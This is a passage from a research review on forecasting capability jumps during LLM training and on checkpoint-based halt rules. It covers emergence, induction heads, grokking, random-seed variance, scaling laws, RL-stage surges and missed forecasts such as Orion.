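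This is the strongest evidence here that some abilities have a real starting point. But the scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so a developer testing every checkpoint would see the rise begin and have time to react. The flat stretch before the threshold is more worrying, because developers can't tell from it when the rise will begin. The continuous measures covered only the multiple-choice exams, so error accumulation could still explain the flat stretch on the maths problems.

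The loss account has limits too. Du and colleagues warn that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable, so their figure of 2.2 describes only their own models. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an openly available model, in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. They trained one version on only the new language and another on the new language plus some English. The two versions ended with almost the same loss in the target language, but their scores differed by up to seven points.

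Three more studies, as Berti and colleagues describe them, complicate the picture:

- Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random starting point. Around the scale where the ability appears, the runs split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't. The chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size, and the split remained under a continuous metric in a separate experiment on MMLU questions.
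- Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of the mixture, a model learned essentially none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above it, learning took off. Model size had a similar threshold, and both appeared in the loss itself.
- Sun and Wang compared thousands of openly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them, though the curves went up and down in waves.

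Sun and Wang's result is weaker evidence against jumps than the number of models suggests, because if individual models jump at different sizes, averaging over thousands of them would smooth the jumps away. Zhao and colleagues' result could matter more for a checkpoint rule. A frontier developer trains one very large model and can't afford to repeat the run 200 times to see how often an ability appears. Even a perfect forecast might then give only a 40% chance that the ability will appear. But Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from toy tasks and from small models that they partly reset and trained further, so it may not apply to frontier runs.

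Dangerous specialist knowledge probably makes up a tiny share of any training mixture. If Gu and colleagues' result holds outside their synthetic data, a larger model might begin to learn such material even though its predecessors saw it in training and failed to learn it.

### Korean holidays and zodiac signs

Error accumulation looks like a good explanation for the results in Son, Ko and Choi's *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025). They wrote a program to generate questions that need some knowledge of Korean customs and several steps of simple reasoning. One kind takes five steps and asks for a date, such as three days after a birthday that fell just before a national holiday, converted to the lunar calendar. Another takes up to seven steps and asks for somebody's zodiac sign, given clues about people's ages, including who speaks politely to whom.

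Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs scored close to zero. Above that, scores rose sharply, and OpenAI's o1 did best with an average of 45%. Son and colleagues then looked at each step separately, using GPT-4o to mark the answers and find where they went wrong. They fitted straight lines to the weaker models' scores and found that these predicted the five best models' scores on every intermediate step, but not on the last. Since the last step in a zodiac question is a simple division, they doubt that the stronger models had gained a new ability there, and suggest that errors from earlier steps had accumulated.

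The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, and errors compound much less over seven steps than over 32. A model that is right half the time on each of seven steps would get under 1% of the questions right. To reach 48%, it would need to be right 90% of the time on each step, which is a large improvement even when measured per step. With only 50 questions of each kind, the scores are also fairly coarse. Still, the results suggest that a developer tracking the intermediate steps would have seen the smaller models improving while the headline score stayed near zero.

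### When the harm is all or nothing too

Scoring without partial credit is a reasonable way to describe some kinds of harm, even if it may be a poor way to measure arithmetic. An attacker breaking into a server may have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, gain wider access and avoid being noticed, and a failure at any point can end the attempt. A laboratory protocol that goes wrong at step 30 may produce nothing usable. If a model improves from 90% to 98% on each step of a 32-step attack, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 52%, so the risk to the victim jumps even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

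Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the related philosophical point that switching to a continuous metric changes the shape of the curve but not whether the model has acquired the ability. So calling the jump an artifact of the metric bears on whether people could have predicted it, not on whether the model is now dangerous.

Real attackers can often try again, which mostly makes the risk worse. With a 3% chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts give roughly even odds that at least one works, and 100 give about 95%. Even the model at 80% per step, whose benchmark score would be practically zero, would have a better-than-even chance over 1,000 attempts. Attempts are not fully independent, since a model that doesn't understand a step may fail at it every time, and a defender may notice the first few hundred. Still, attacks that are easy to repeat could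 become dangerous well before the score rises noticeably above zero. Laboratory work is harder to repeat because each attempt takes time and materials.

People can also correct a model's mistakes. A model at 90% per step gets about three of the 32 steps wrong on average, and an expert who spots those mistakes may not need a better model. A novice probably wouldn't spot them, so the model's unaided success rate understates the danger from skilled users more than from unskilled ones.

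A developer can also use this arithmetic to set a level trigger that gives advance warning. Suppose a company decides that a 10% chance of completing a particular 32-step attack is too high. That corresponds to a success rate of about 93% per step, so the company can watch the per-step score approach 93% over several checkpoints while the full score still looks negligible.

An average across steps can hide a weak step, however. Suppose a model gets 31 of a task's 32 steps right 99% of the time and the remaining one only 5% of the time. Its average is 96%, but it completes the whole task under 4% of the time. If that one step improves to 90%, the average rises by less than three points, but the full success rate rises to 66%. A developer would have to track each step separately and focus on the worst. Testing steps in isolation would also fail to show that a model was learning to catch its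 own mistakes. If a model at 90% per step began to notice half of its errors and retry those steps once, its full success rate would go from 3% to about 16%, with no change in how well it did each step the first time. As with any level trigger, this approach also requires someone to have foreseen the attack.

For a surprise trigger, the compounding is mostly a nuisance. Suppose a developer forecasts 95% per step, which implies 19% on the full task, and the forecast is wrong by a single point. The full score could be 14% or 27%. A rule that stopped training whenever the full score came in more than five points above the forecast would stop this run over a one-point error. (How accurate such forecasts are in practice is a separate matter.)

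Like the invented Runs B and C, two equally capable models could be treated differently, here because their developers used different forecasting methods. If a model's score on the full attack rose from 3% to 52%, a developer who had extended the trend in past scores and expected perhaps 10% would have to stop. A developer who had tracked the individual steps and forecast 98% on each would have expected 52% and could continue.

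## What happens between checkpoints of a single run?

Wei and colleagues' graphs compare finished models, but a halt rule would apply to one model while it trains, so we need to know how abilities arrive over time. Researchers have studied this mostly in small models, because they can train many copies and save checkpoints often. Some skills arrive within a very short stretch of training, often with no visible change in the total loss.

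### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) follows 34 models through training at Anthropic and studies their attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes in information from them in proportion to those weights.

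An induction head uses this to continue text that repeats. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

1. A previous-token head copies into each token some information about the token before it. The token "Dursley" therefore carries a trace of "Mrs".
2. When "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head searches for a token with that trace, finds "Dursley" and raises its probability.

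Induction heads work on any repeated sequence, even a random one, but they can also make predictions worse. Models that had formed them got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To see when in-context learning developed, Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of the run. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is perhaps 1% to 2% of training. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads together, showed neither change.

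In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced this ability to learn from earlier text, so the heads were causing it. For the large models, the evidence is only correlational, and it is coarse because the team had about 15 snapshots of each run.

The change showed up as a small bump in the total loss, but only because repetition matters in almost any text. Olsson and colleagues think that most interesting behaviours, such as arithmetic, would have a microscopic effect on the loss curve. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and the probability the model gives those tokens jumps from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045, which is too little to notice.

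### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between memorising the training examples and learning the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a model with about 400,000 parameters on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. It answered those almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on unseen equations until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

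Training accuracy gave no warning because it was already near its maximum. The loss on unseen equations rose until about step 100,000, so anyone watching it would have wrongly thought the model was getting worse.

Grokking depends heavily on the set-up, though. The delay was longest when the model had barely enough data, and with more data the accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or less together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Frontier pretraining uses enormous amounts of data, so such a long delay seems unlikely for common skills. Topics that are rare in the data may be closer to Power and colleagues' conditions.

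### The same recipe with different luck

Berti and colleagues' survey mentions runs that split into those that learn a task and those that don't. The experiments are from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), and their details matter for forecasting a single run.

The addition models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on sums of 40. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At the smallest sizes, every model failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some succeeded fully while others still failed badly. Someone who trained only one model per size could see performance stay flat and then jump at the first size where their seed happened to succeed.

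The MMLU experiment used real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Training 80 of these from scratch would have cost too much, so the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions.

- With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the 80 smaller models scored near zero.
- With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing.
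- Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better.
- The larger model had no failures at 10%.

The models that failed were mostly unable to answer in multiple-choice format, so the skill was fairly trivial. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, but the ordinary pretraining loss of the same 80 models formed a single smooth hump, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models had learned the format.

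A surprise trigger is hard to use if runs with the same recipe can end with very different scores. Suppose 60% of runs would score zero on some test and 40% would score 90. The average is 36, and a developer who forecast 36 would be wrong by at least 36 points either way. A rule that halts training when a score misses the forecast would stop every successful run. A better forecast would give both outcomes and their odds, and then neither result should count as a surprise, but a developer with a single run can't estimate those odds.

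### What changes inside the model

Pythia is a family of openly available models with 154 saved checkpoints per run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. They gave the models short prompts with one correct next token, such as a repeating string or a numbered list to continue.

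All ten models at the two largest sizes eventually succeeded on the repeated string, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at quite different times. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring method didn't create this jump.

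They traced it to sparse attention patterns, meaning that a head concentrates on a few tokens and ignores the rest. For the repeated string, it goes roughly like this:

1. At first the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Only a couple of tokens matter for the answer, and the information from them gets diluted.
2. Within a short stretch of training, several heads learn where to look. One learns to attend to the previous token, and another learns to find the token it should copy.
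3. Once both are in place, the rest of the network receives the information it needs, and the correct answer becomes likely.

To test whether attention was the bottleneck, the team ran the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it on the same prompt. They then forced up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint to use the later one's attention patterns. With no other changes, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the performance. This is good evidence, but the team chose the heads by how much each one helped on that same prompt, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is.

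So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task required. A failed test doesn't show that a model is far from having an ability, and further training might quickly add what is missing.

Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. Longer inputs turned gradual learning into long plateaus followed by sudden drops in loss. With the longest inputs, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the team nudged the models' attention towards the right places. Models with more heads did better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models learn earlier.

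Baherwani and colleagues caution that their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills are elementary. They also found that different examples of the same task jumped at different times. A real benchmark with hundreds of questions would add up many small jumps, so the total score could rise quite steadily.

### Forecasting the onset

If one skill depends on another, the earlier skill could act as a warning of the later one. Induction heads are a natural test case, since they depend on a previous-token head. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox predict when induction heads will form from training settings such as batch size and context length, so their formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast each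 run individually. This single-author preprint used one consumer graphics card and very small models, so it is best read as a demonstration of a method.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an invented language, changing only the seed. An alarm went off for each model when its score for previous-token attention passed 0.10. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the jump had practically begun.

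The forecasts were also fairly precise. On 15 runs that Howe had held back, the actual onset always fell within the forecast interval, which was about 300 steps wide. But all 30 models learned the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the middle of that range would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The individual forecasts are a real improvement on this, though the onset varied only modestly between seeds.

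Howe then looked for false alarms. The alarm never went off in 10 runs on a version of the language with no repetition, where the models had no reason to learn induction. For a harder test, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. The alarm went off in all 10 runs on that language, although the models could not learn induction.

A stricter rule fixed this by raising an alarm only if the model also showed early signs of copying repeated text. It gave no false alarms in either language, and in the trap language the median warning time was 1,900 steps.

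The trap matters more for policy than the 0.977. A useful component skill will often develop for harmless reasons. A model that learns to read network logs may be developing the ability to hack servers, or it may just be good at reading them. Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that frontier developers have no repeat runs or deliberately blocked runs on which to check an alarm.

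The warning time also changed with the training settings, and more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the batch size. The ratio between the step at which the skill arrived and the step at which the alarm sounded was steadier. It was about 1.19 across 80 runs, and this held in five new runs with a learning rate that Howe had not used before.

### Larger models with public checkpoints

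OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few families of larger models with many public checkpoints. Howe found that the previous-token head forms before induction in OLMo too. OLMo-2 had the head but not induction at 1 billion tokens, and it had both at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe tested. The jump happened somewhere between those two points, and the public checkpoints don't show how sudden it was.

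The gaps between checkpoints can be much wider. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracks when OLMo-2 models stop answering with a label on prompts where each label has appeared only once. The 1-billion-parameter model gave a label on 60% of these prompts at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion. The drop could have been sudden or gradual over the half a trillion tokens in between.

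For bigger models, the order in which skills appear may be easier to predict than when each one appears. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, including Pythia 12B and OLMo-2 13B, on 91 simple tasks. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.81, even though the models came from four families and were trained on different data. They mostly learned combined tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, after learning the parts.

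Developers can check a surprise against this. A skill that arrives early but in the usual order may just mean that the run is going well, while one that arrives before its supposed components deserves a closer look. Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on it, by comparing the model's internal representations of different tasks. However, they used the other tasks' scores from the same point in training, so the method estimates performance on an untested skill and doesn't give advance warning.

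In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, with prompts that tempt a model into a shallow mistake. One prompt has three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a fourth whose answer is 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

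Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, while scores on the special tests swung even when Wen and colleagues measured probabilities instead of correct answers. The researchers suggest that a model has limited capacity, so general methods compete with shallow ones, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. Larger models handled the easier tests more reliably, but their scores swung in the same way on harder ones.

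A developer who tested only the last two of those checkpoints would have seen a rise of nearly 82 points in 20 billion tokens. Hillebrandt's rule would have stopped the run, although the model had scored just as well 40 billion tokens earlier. Presumably it could do the subtraction all along, but the pattern sometimes misled it.

The latest checkpoint is not always the most capable. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick a strong checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion, then gave both the same maths training. After that training, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. A developer that halts a run and goes back to an older checkpoint therefore can't assume that the older one is weaker.

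The small-model findings partly carry over to larger models. Sudden changes do happen in models with tens of billions of parameters, and they don't always show up in total loss. But the studies measured copying, labelling and trick questions, and none shows a dangerous ability going from absent to present between two checkpoints of a frontier model.

### Jumps in the RL stage

Research on the RL stage also uses the word "grokking", but to mean a sudden rise in performance on the training tasks themselves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to solve programming puzzles. The share of solutions that passed every test stayed low for a long time, then surged. Performance collapsed with further training. The same plateau and surge appeared when the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls, and in a 14-billion-parameter model on related puzzles.

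*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of why this happens when a developer mixes short and long tasks. The model masters the short tasks first. On the long ones, it earns a reward only for a correct final answer, and early on it mostly gets there by lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Once it can solve the long tasks properly often enough, the reward becomes informative and the model improves rapidly.

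In the earlier example of a 32-step task, a model that completes each step correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A developer watching only the reward on that task would see it stay near zero until shortly before the jump, but the success rate on shorter tasks would rise earlier.

The theory depends on simplifying assumptions, and the experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones. Still, an automatic halt might be most disruptive here, because a surge in performance on the training tasks is often what the developer is trying to produce.

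### How often to test

If a change takes 1% of a run, a developer needs about 100 evenly spaced checkpoints to be sure one falls inside it. In a 90-day run, that means a checkpoint every 22 hours. The Frontier Model Forum says even automated benchmark comparisons take days, so training would be past that checkpoint before the results came in.

Under Howe's ratio, the warning gets longer as the run goes on, which suggests a different testing schedule. The table applies the ratio to a run that processes tokens at a steady pace. Testing at intervals of half the warning time would leave at least half of the warning to act on.

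| Precursor appears | Ability follows | Warning | Longest gap between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 1.2 | 4.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Day 10 | Day 11.9 | 1.9 days | 23 hours |
| Day 50 | Day 59.5 | 9.5 days | 4.8 days |

The gaps grow with time, whereas Hillebrandt wants them to shrink as a run uses more compute, because larger models are more dangerous. That seems a better guide than a ratio measured on one harmless skill in tiny models. Even if the ratio held, early tests would have to be very quick. A sensible compromise is to run a few quick tests often, particularly of component skills, and save the slow assessments for planned points and odd-looking results.

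Even frequent tests can underestimate what a partly trained model could do. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models that completed a full training schedule on the same number of tokens. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and on maths. A developer normally plans the learning rate for the whole run, so a checkpoint taken partway through hasn't had the final stage of its schedule. Someone who stole it could perhaps improve it by completing that stage on a small amount of data.

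Developers can save checkpoints much more often than they test them, then test the saved ones after a surprising result to find when the change happened. Baherwani and colleagues did this by repeatedly halving the range, which locates a jump among 154 checkpoints in about eight tests. This method assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has learned it. That held for their short prompts, but on OLMo3's trick questions the search could have landed on the one checkpoint that scored zero.

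## How well can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

A rule that halts training after an unexpected capability jump can only be as reliable as the forecasts it uses. Developers can predict a large model's loss very accurately from much smaller models. Test scores are harder to predict, and scores on tests for dangerous abilities are probably the hardest.

### Forecasting the loss

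The scaling laws that developers use for loss go back to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The formula given earlier, a power law that falls towards a floor, uses compute alone. A fuller version separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

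Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and e is the floor. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. Researchers train a set of small models and fit the five constants to the results. Since a run takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, the formula also gives the best split of a compute budget between model size and data.

Loss is easy to extrapolate partly because sudden gains in narrow skills barely affect it. Each tenfold increase in compute also removes the same fraction of the gap between L(C) and its floor, so the gap plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the forecaster only has to extend that line.

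The choice of formula still matters. The forum post *GPT-4 Predictions* explains that Kaplan and colleagues' results favoured using ten times the compute to train about five times the parameters on twice the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally. With a hundred times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' approach gives about 25 times the parameters and 4 times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues' gives 10 times each. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tested several formulas on seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the 400 runs used for fitting. Its own formula predicted the large runs' losses substantially better than Hoffmann and colleagues' did.

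### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts for a frontier model. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without using any of its partial results, the company very accurately forecast the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

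OpenAI also forecast a downstream capability, the pass rate on short Python problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It sorted coding problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

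A thousandfold extrapolation requires accurate constants. If the small models have a typical pass rate of 10% and the constant k is 0.2, a thousand times the compute would raise the pass rate to about 56%. If k were 0.18, the result would be 51%, and if it were 0.22, it would be 60%. These figures are invented, but they give an idea of how precisely OpenAI must have fitted its curve.

However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every smaller model could solve at least once given enough tries. The formula needs a pass rate above zero, so the method can't handle tests that smaller models all fail completely, as they often do on tests for dangerous abilities.

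OpenAI says that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when it already knows how the bet turned out. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the bigger ones did worse at this. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it would fail.

OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A rule that halts training after an unexpected capability jump would need such predictions, along with a margin of error, which the published GPT-4 curves didn't have.

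### Forecasting test scores

The obvious way to forecast a benchmark score is to plot existing models' scores against their training compute and extend the curve. Owen (2024) did this with straight lines and S-shaped curves, using public models from different developers, according to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Pooling developers is a problem because some get much more capable models than others from the same compute.

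Ruan and colleagues got round this by putting measured ability in place of compute:

1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming.
2. They compressed each model's scores into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. One of them, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80% on its own.
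3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on some other, harder test from those three numbers.

If E is the error rate on the harder test, S stands for the three numbers and C is compute, then

ln(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β·S + α

S ≈ θ ln C + ν

The constants β and α depend on the test, while θ and ν depend on the model family. A developer with a more efficient recipe has a larger θ.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict how 30 stronger ones would perform on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The tasks were word unscrambling, questions in Farsi and two arithmetic tasks. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models. Performance on all four tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the predictions were accurate. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. Wei and colleagues had only a few model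 sizes per curve, which may be why the same rises looked abrupt to them.

They also predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two agent benchmarks from weaker models. In May 2024 they registered forecasts for future models, and four months later they checked those forecasts against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up.

These results are impressive, but a checkpoint rule could make only limited use of them. The method takes the new model's scores on ordinary tests as input, so it can forecast one test from the others partway through a run but can't produce a forecast before training starts. The curve could be fitted only if the weaker models scored at least slightly above chance, and the agent result is based on just one held-out model for one benchmark and two for the other.

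Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for downstream tasks extrapolate reliably, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). One common method predicts task scores from the loss. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this method assumes that average loss is enough to predict every task and that scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. The Llama 2 experiment with new languages contradicts the first assumption, since near-identical losses came with different scores.

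Patel and colleagues tested how well loss ranks 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of 0.36 with the true order, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then gave each model solutions written by a strong AI model and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. A combination of these measurements ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that Patel and colleagues had not used to choose the combination.

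They also forecast scores from early checkpoints over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods. This looks like the most promising approach for dangerous skills because it provides a measurement even when the model scores zero. But it requires written solutions to the dangerous task, and a developer should not want to keep a worked example of making a pathogen.

### Why multiple-choice scores wobble

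Rylan Schaeffer argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in capability came from the choice of metric. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting to the incorrect options in multiple-choice tests.

To get a multiple-choice question right, a model must give the correct option more probability than any single wrong one. Extra compute usually raises the probability of the correct option quite steadily. The probability on each wrong option also changes, and much less predictably. In this invented example, the correct option gains five points each time the model grows:

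| Model | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | Right | 0.655 |
| Medium | 35% | 45% | 10% | 10% | Wrong | 0.645 |
| Large | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Right | 0.48 |

A forecaster who knew exactly how the probability of the correct option would improve would still get the medium model wrong. Switching to the Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't fix the forecast, because the score hardly moves at first and then improves a lot. This result is less encouraging than the 2023 paper's, where switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps vanish, because it means a smoother curve isn't always easier to predict.

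Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects the link between compute and performance, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

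They argue that these swings don't average out over a benchmark, because a shift away from one tempting wrong answer needn't offset a shift towards another. That may be so, but they measured only single questions. They also cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends in results combined over dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. Agent tasks have no list of wrong options, so this particular problem doesn't affect them.

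### Forecasting the RL stage

Since much of the recent gain in capability comes from post-training, a forecast that stops at the end of pretraining isn't much use. Researchers began to publish scaling laws for the RL stage in earnest in 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

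R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting level and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained on to 100,000. The later scores followed the curve closely, as did those of a larger model when they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

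An S-shaped curve is easier to extend once it has started to flatten. For example, with invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 5,000 hours for M and 1 for B, the score is 56.4% at 50,000 hours and 58.1% at 100,000, so a forecast of no change between the two would be off by less than two points. Forecasting this way also requires a stable training recipe, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues tested mostly on maths problems from the same collection as the training problems.

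*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the forecasts on other kinds of task. The researchers fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs, the S-shaped curve above and a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly, and nothing in those steps would have shown a forecaster which to trust. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the model trained on maths and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. The forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning.

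In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained chess models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then used RL to teach them puzzles. For a given amount of RL, the loss at the end of pretraining predicted the final puzzle score well. Longer pretraining also made the models improve faster under RL, and a 1-billion-parameter maths model showed the same pattern. If this holds at a much larger scale and for messier work than chess, a developer could make a first forecast of the finished model before RL begins. Messier work is an obstacle because it involves more kinds of data. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that forecasts for agent training have to treat tasks, environments and recorded attempts as separate quantities.

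*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the random-seed experiments) broadly tested forecasts made from the early part of a run. For 682 real training runs, each forecaster received the first 20% of the curve, the settings and the code. A score of 0 meant the forecasts were no better than assuming the last value seen would continue, and 1 meant they were perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On RL reward curves, the best scores were 0.43 and 0.13, respectively. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail.

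A frontier developer should do better than that, because it has records of many similar runs of its own. Adding related runs to the prompt cut the forecasters' error on loss curves by 39%. But the forecasters had already seen a fifth of each run, and on RL rewards the best of them cut the lazy guess's error by less than half.

### Orion and other misses

In May 2024, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* relays a report by The Information that the finished model beat its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee said it might not be better at coding at all. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it was widely seen as disappointing.

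The account of Orion comes secondhand from unnamed employees. It also doesn't show that the scaling law for loss had failed, because a model can reach its predicted loss and still disappoint its users. Altman gave no number for "significantly better," so nobody can say how far Orion fell short.

According to Transformer, Epoch AI believes that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 but was better because OpenAI had put more into teaching it to reason. Someone forecasting from pretraining compute would have overestimated GPT-4.5 and underestimated GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any other model at the time, but testers didn't rate it much higher than smaller rivals.

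Forecasts can also miss gains in ability if they leave out how long a model will be given to think. Obsolete quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that 20 seconds of thinking per hand improved a poker bot as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

### Counting a miss in interval widths

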